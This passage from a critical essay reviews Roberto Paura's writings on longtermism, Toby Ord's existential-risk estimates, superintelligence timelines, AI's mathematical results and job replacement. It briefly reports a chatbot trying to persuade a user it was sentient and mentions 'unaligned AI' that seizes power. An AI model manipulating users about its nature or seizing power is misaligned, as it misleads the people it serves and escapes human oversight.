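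Chiusi accuses Musk of technological solutionism, Evgeny Morozov's term for treating social and political problems as engineering problems. In Chiusi's account, Musk wants to "solve" the future by putting engineers in charge and treats politics as an obstacle. Longtermism sets him apart from other technology billionaires. Musk says he favours rules for AI, yet Chiusi finds him absent from the debate on the European Union's AI law and from campaigns against biometric surveillance and discriminatory algorithms. Musk instead supported the Asilomar Principles, a list of general statements that Chiusi considers vague.

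Paura accepts nearly all of this, and adds that Musk undoubtedly cares more about settling Mars than about helping governments move away from fossil fuels. "Undoubtedly" is too strong, given Musk's work on electric cars and solar batteries, which Paura has just described. Paura disagrees mainly with some of Musk's critics. The philosopher Émile Torres called longtermism the most dangerous secular creed in the world, and the journalist Andrea Daniele Signorelli called it a millenarian sect. Paura fears that such labels will be applied to anyone who talks about the distant future.

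Paura's best example of mainstream concern for the long term is the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, which in 2013 called for world institutions to take more account of the future. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired it, and its members included the economist Amartya Sen and Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile. Paura asks whether they were extremists too. The same Oxford school also produced Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so critics can't easily use affiliation to separate respectable long-term thinkers from disreputable ones. Paura also partly defends the longtermists' worry about falling birth rates. Societies tend to have fewer children as they get richer, but they also consume more, so a smaller population could do more damage to the environment.

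None of this quite answers Torres, because one can support the commission and still reject the doctrine that humanity's long-run potential should come before the needs of people alive now. Paura's reply addresses readers who confuse the two. He has a political fear that if everyone else stops talking about the long term, techno-solutionists will design the future for rich, white, Western men, and the rest of us will be left in the extended present.

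### Ord's numbers

Paura takes up one specific complaint about longtermism. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave some 80 million people who could rebuild, whereas one that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. Paura says that longtermists therefore always give priority to preventing the second kind, and this seems to put climate change below an asteroid impact, even though climate change is enormously more probable.

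Paura cites three probabilities for this century from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord: 1 in 150 million for an extinction-level asteroid impact, 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from climate change, and 1 in 10 for one from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims don't match human values. By these estimates, an existential catastrophe from climate change is 150,000 times as likely as an extinction-level asteroid impact, and one from unaligned AI is 100 times as likely as one from climate change.

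The first number doesn't measure the same thing as the other two. Works in Progress' *Asteroid spotting* (2021) explains that 1 in 150 million is Ord's figure for the chance that an asteroid some ten kilometres across, about as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits the Earth in the next hundred years. People might survive such an impact, and the figure leaves out smaller asteroids and comets. Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021), also citing Ord, puts the chance of a hit by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide at about 1 in 120,000, with a similar figure for comets. Ord's estimate of an existential catastrophe from all such impacts is about 1 in a million. Compared like for like, climate change is a thousand times more likely to ruin humanity's future than an asteroid or comet. That ratio is far smaller than 150,000 but still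 large enough for Paura's purpose.

Paura calls Ord's figures calculations, but some are personal estimates. Asteroid risk can be calculated from observations. Astronomers have tracked over 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and very probably all those over ten. Newberry reports that the chance of a ten-kilometre impact in a century was 1 in 1.5 million before the search, which cut it a hundredfold. No similar survey can be done for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that the estimates of catastrophe are Ord's own, and that he warns each could easily be three times too high or too low. With errors of that size in opposite directions, AI could be anywhere from about 11 to 900 times as dangerous as climate change. The post suggests that even this margin of error may be too narrow. It also raises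 the question of what "unaligned AI" includes. Ord doesn't make clear whether his 1 in 10 covers both a machine that seizes power and an obedient one owned by a tyrant, which are different dangers.

The figures contradict the charge that longtermists rank climate change below asteroids, but they are consistent with the broader charge that longtermists rank it low, since AI is now far above it. The gap may have grown, because Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk from climate change was falling.

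Longtermists also multiply a probability by what humanity stands to lose, which can give strange results. Newberry estimates that the asteroid search cost $600 million. If we count only the roughly 1.9 billion people a medium-sized impact could kill, the search saved lives at about $31,600 each. Newberry then counts everyone who might live if humanity spread through the solar system, and assumes that a ten-kilometre asteroid has at least a 1% chance of wiping us out. On those assumptions, each dollar spent on the same search saves about 500 million future lives. A critic who finds the second result absurd can still think it sensible to watch for asteroids, and Paura's defence of long-term thinking doesn't depend on that result.

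### How near is superintelligence?

In the same essay, Paura says that superintelligence "is not around the corner and may never exist". This is much more skeptical than Paura's 2017 essay and closer to Pinna's view, but it isn't a retraction, because the 2017 essay called the paperclip scenario plausible without giving a date.

Many forecasters now expect superintelligence sooner than they did. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord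 objects that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies can do without both, because they mostly need someone to try countless ideas and keep the ones that improve models.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a discussion with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would speed up AI research so much that a decade of progress took about six months. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of this above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering without becoming dramatically different in nature.

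Paura's view that superintelligence "may never exist" is still defensible. The view that it is "not around the corner" was common in 2023 but is much harder to hold now that one of the doubters allows up to a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030. The forecasts also deserve some suspicion, since Patel's forecast moved by several years in three months.

Paura's practical conclusion doesn't depend on when superintelligence might arrive. Paura writes that thinking about the risks of future AI is not necessarily bad "if it does not come at the expense of present problems". This defence is perhaps too modest. A city that strengthens its bridges against earthquakes has less money to fix potholes, but that doesn't make the bridge work a mistake. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is even roughly right, it would be worth giving up some progress on present problems to reduce the risk.

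### Does worry about the future crowd out the present?

Whether there is such a cost is partly a question of fact. Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms such as biased algorithms, and helps technology companies to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and find its premises poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT explains that at least as well as talk of doom does, and more money could pay for work on both kinds of problem. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and which Musk has funded.)

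Politicians' time is harder to increase than investment. Bareis and colleagues, who side with the critics, show that the fear of extinction has reached senior politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about it to the European Parliament in 2023, and a Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made companies responsible for reducing the risk of catastrophe. These examples show that politicians paid attention, but not how they would otherwise have spent the time. Chiusi's complaint about Musk has the same weakness. Musk, whom Chiusi describes as basically a libertarian, may have stayed away from the European debate because he was thinking about superintelligence or because he dislikes regulation.

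## Generative AI, imagination and the replacement of people

In 2025 Paura turned from hypothetical machines to generative AI, which people were already using to produce text and images. That June, he asked in *La grande (dis)illusione tra IA e next big thing* ("The great (dis)illusion between AI and the next big thing") why life doesn't feel like *Star Trek*, given that talking computers, virtual reality and 3D printers already exist.

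The essay reviews three books. One is *AI & Conflicts 02*, a critical collection with a contribution by the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli. Another is by Ethan Mollick, an American business school professor who is hopeful about working alongside AI. The third is about quantum computers. Paura mostly sides with Pasquinelli and finds Mollick naive.

In 2017, researchers at Google proposed the Transformer, a design that lets a program use the context of a passage, and not only the last word, to predict what comes next. Large language models learn by making such predictions over enormous amounts of text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a few months later Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in its successor, GPT-4. Mollick spent three sleepless nights after discovering that the new systems could do almost all of his teaching job. In Paura's account, disappointment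 followed this initial excitement.

### Machines that only seemed intelligent

Paura writes that the models "pretended to be intelligent, but they were not", and that they confidently gave wrong answers. One tried to persuade Mollick that it was sentient by arguing that sentience comes in degrees. Mollick calls such systems "the exact opposite of predictable and reliable", and Paura adds that they are liars and narcissists. In 2017 Paura dismissed describing software this way as magical thinking, so the description is presumably a metaphor here. Without the metaphor, the claim is that fluent writing led people to overestimate the models, which was often true in 2023.

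But a wrong answer doesn't show that a model has no intelligence, just as a failed exam doesn't show that a student has none. Pasquinelli makes a more general argument. He would replace the question "Can a machine think?" with "Can a statistical model think?", and he concludes that AI is not intelligent but a tool for perceiving patterns beyond the reach of the human mind. A lot depends on the definition of intelligence. If it means achieving goals, as it does for VanRullen, then models that write complex software and prove theorems have a good deal of it, and Paura's claim is wrong. If it requires understanding or experience, these achievements can't settle whether models have it.

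Paura calls generative AIs "statistical variants of ourselves, simply faster". People wanted machines that could do what people can't, he says, but generative AIs reason as people do and make the same mistakes. Until recently, he says, people could trick one into believing that a kilo of iron weighs more than a kilo of hay.

This is Paura's own view, and it is hard to reconcile with Pasquinelli's. Paura approvingly quotes Pasquinelli's remark that AI perceives patterns people can't, which would make it more than a faster version of us. And if the models reason as people do, they should sometimes have new ideas, but Paura goes on to deny that they do.

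### Can a model produce anything new?

I. J. Good predicted that an intelligent machine would be humanity's last invention, because machines would make all the later ones. Paura finds the actual machines boring, because readers can recognise an AI's text within a few lines, however hard its user has worked to improve it, and the images all share one style. He explains this by citing Pasquinelli, who writes that machine learning "never invents codes and worlds" and only reproduces the statistical frequencies of past data. Pasquinelli calls this the "undetectability of the new", meaning that these programs can neither recognise nor produce something new and unexpected.

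Mathematics is a good test because mathematicians can usually establish whether a result is new and correct. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to compute a point's new coordinates from its old ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map expands or shrinks volume around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. Mathematicians conjectured that another polynomial map could then always reverse it. To refute this, somebody had to find a map that meets the determinant condition but still sends two points, some distance apart, to the same place.

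By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. He also thought that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it, so the model probably did not just try every possibility.

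Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of a given number scattered on a plane, can lie exactly one unit apart, and he believed that no arrangement could do much better than a suitably scaled square grid. The model proved him wrong. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

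These results refute the claim that generative AI can't produce anything new. Neither counterexample was in the past data, because nobody had found one before. Pasquinelli could reply that the models only recombined known methods, but mathematicians do that most of the time too. A stronger reply would be that people had posed both problems decades earlier, and that a proof can be checked in a way that a novel or a political idea can't. If by "codes and worlds" he means whole new ways of describing things, disproving an old conjecture isn't an example. The results also don't answer Ord's similar doubt, that AI has shown little sign of opening up new fields.

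The complaint about style is harder to assess. Plenty of AI writing is bland and easy to spot, but a reader who says he can always spot it doesn't know how many AI texts he has mistaken for human work.

### Storms and weak signals

Paura draws on Pasquinelli's argument to conclude that AI has no real predictive capacity. Simple statistical programs could extrapolate trends decades ago, but Paura says extrapolation is no longer enough when noticing a weak signal early can be "a matter of life and death".

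This is false as a claim about prediction in general. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. An extra day of useful warning can also save lives on a coast. Pasquinelli's argument is about machine learning in general, so it covers this model even though the model isn't a chatbot.

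Forecasting storms doesn't settle the claim about weak signals in society, though. Hurricanes follow the same physics every year, there are decades of records to learn from, and publishing a forecast doesn't change a storm's course. Forecasters also find out within a week how well they did.

Suppose instead that teenagers in a few towns stop learning to drive. This could be the first sign that private cars are starting to disappear, or it could mean that a driving school has closed. A program that reads every local newspaper may well notice the change before a person does. But the past data may contain nothing like it, carmakers may react once they hear of it, and it could take twenty years to find out what it meant.

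A program may also mistake a meaningless correlation for a real connection, a danger Pasquinelli calls "algorithmic apophenia". With enough data, it can always find some statistical link between how much cheese people eat, their ethnicity and their credit score. Pinna raised much the same worry in 2017 about patterns that aren't there.

Businesses are already being told the opposite. Osservatorio AI4Innovation's *AI e declino demografico* (2026), the slides for a webinar held in March, lists Paura on a panel about generative AI, productivity and scenarios for 2030. The organisers promise that AI can detect weak signals in real time from patents, scientific papers and online conversations, and correct experts' biases by suggesting counter-intuitive connections. They offer no test of these claims, and the slides don't show what Paura thinks. Apophenia would also produce counter-intuitive connections,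 so a company paying for such a service needs a way to check whether the connections are real.

In a fair test, the program and a group of futurists would each list the most important signals, and someone would compare the lists with events ten years later. The futurists might not do better, since by Paura's own account their field missed the fall of the Berlin Wall. Until somebody runs such a test, Paura's doubt about weak signals is reasonable, but it applies to people as much as to machines.

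### Nothing better to ask for

Paura then considers whether quantum computers will be the next disappointment. *Star Trek* fans dreamed that they would make teleportation possible or defeat major diseases. The physicists Benenti, Casati and Montangero, who wrote the third book under review, suggest they could provide more precise GPS, better medical diagnosis, AI that uses less energy, and delivery routes that avoid tolls and traffic jams. Paura wonders whether Bohr and Einstein would have expected their discoveries to end up solving problems of "low engineering". The physicists reply that these are only the first ideas, since nobody yet knows what a quantum computer could do.

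For Paura, the problem is that machines do what we want. If we built AIs to write texts and make pictures in our place, it was "because nothing better occurred to us". He suggests that utopias have perhaps disappeared along with the ability to imagine them, in an extended present where the accounting logic of capitalism has absorbed even the future.

The claim that nothing better occurred to anyone is too strong. Some people asked for better hurricane forecasts, and others asked for answers to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But Paura is mainly talking about social imagination, and a better forecast doesn't change who can afford to live away from the flood plain. The results in mathematics and meteorology neither weaken nor support that part of the argument. Paura offers no evidence that people imagine less than they used to. A historian could look for some,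 for instance by comparing the futures depicted in party manifestos or popular fiction across several decades.

The word "we" is also a problem. When Mollick says that billions of people can use language models to become more productive, Paura objects that they have access only as users, can't change the code, and may never have wanted AI to make them more productive. Mollick also says that delegating insignificant tasks makes us feel freer, but Paura points out that Mollick asks ChatGPT how to write his next chapter, which is creative work. These are good objections, but they count against the idea that the machines do what "we" want, because the companies chose what to build.

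Other evidence in the essay supports this. Domenico Quaranta, another contributor to *AI & Conflicts 02*, calls generative AI a "plagiarising technology". Companies trained it on copyrighted work without paying, so artists who had spent years campaigning against copyright now defend it. These artists had imagined an internet where everyone could share and adapt everyone else's work, but they lacked the power to bring it about. Paura, too, blames the predatory instinct of the big technology monopolies for ending the utopian dream of the internet. If so, the banality of AI may have more to do with who owns the computers than with a failure of imagination.

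### People and horses

Paura ends the essay with its largest claim, that a will to replace human beings lies behind all these innovations and is "the only real though unconscious objective" of the contemporary economy. Paura promises to return to the subject but does not develop it further in the essay.

Paura had made a fuller argument seven years earlier in *Ci sarà ancora posto per l'Uomo nella società post-lavoro?* ("Will there still be a place for Man in the post-work society?"), published in January 2018 on the website of the business newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. The article describes a meeting with trade unionists at which Paura read out a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Paura finds the book's comparison of people with horses particularly disturbing. Paura sides with those who expect a society without work, and believes that machines will have completely replaced human labour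 by the end of this century. The sociologist and former trade unionist Vincenzo Moretti, whom Paura cites as a friendly opponent, thinks that work will change but not end.

Paura then asks whether the human population has already begun to decline, as the horse population did when machines replaced horses. Population and industrial production grew together for as long as factories needed workers. Once machines began to replace workers instead of assisting them, birth rates in the advanced economies fell below the level needed to replace each generation. Parents may be reluctant to have children who will depend on them past the age of thirty.

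Paura puts this forward only as a possibility, and the dates don't fit it well. Birth rates in much of western Europe were already falling in the late nineteenth century, when factories were still taking on workers. Another weakness of the comparison with horses is that they didn't decide how many foals to have, and they couldn't vote or own the tractors that replaced them.

At the 2026 webinar, the Osservatorio AI4Innovation presented the same decline as a shortage of workers. Italy had about 370,000 births in 2024, or 1.18 children per woman, and has fewer than three people of working age for every person over 65. The organisers want AI to multiply what the remaining workers can do. In such a country, a machine may take a job that nobody was available to fill. This is a kind of replacement, but it differs from that of the horses, which lost work they were already doing.

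The American figures are more worrying. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from the pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs. This resembles Paura's fear in 2018 that young people would be shut out of work, since graduates keep applying for jobs without being hired.

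The researchers name AI only as a possible cause, with good reason. April 2023 was five months after the release of ChatGPT, which is very early for companies to have reorganised their offices around it. Higher interest rates or too much hiring during the pandemic could have had the same effect. The figure of 1.5 million also assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued. Total employment rose, so the study doesn't show that people are being replaced across the economy. Its findings are consistent with Paura's forecast for 2100 but can't confirm it.

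No employment figure could show that replacement is the economy's "only real" objective. An economy has no mind, so it can't have an unconscious aim. The most sensible reading is that many companies, each trying to cut its own costs, will together replace people without anyone planning it. That could well happen, but then the aim is profit, as *AI & Conflicts 02* says in a line that Paura quotes, and companies will also hire people whenever they are worth more to the company than they cost. The claim is also surprisingly fatalistic for a futurist. The webinar's organisers at least sketched three paths to 2030, in which companies use AI to cut staff, train people to do more with it, or run many trials with little effect. They said that the outcome depends on choices by companies and governments.

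In 2018 Paura argued that if incomes from work fall towards zero while incomes from capital soar, governments will have to redistribute the money. Paura wanted society to start treating other activities as paid work, including university study, volunteering and care for relatives. Eventually everyone would receive a basic income well above subsistence, though Paura considered this premature because the money wasn't there and attitudes would take decades to change. The alternative Paura described was a population of recluses in front of screens, "leftovers of a world that no longer needs them". On this view the end of wage labour could be a liberation, at least for people who would otherwise have spent their lives down a mine or on an assembly line. In the 2025 essay, however, Paura presents replacement only as a threat.
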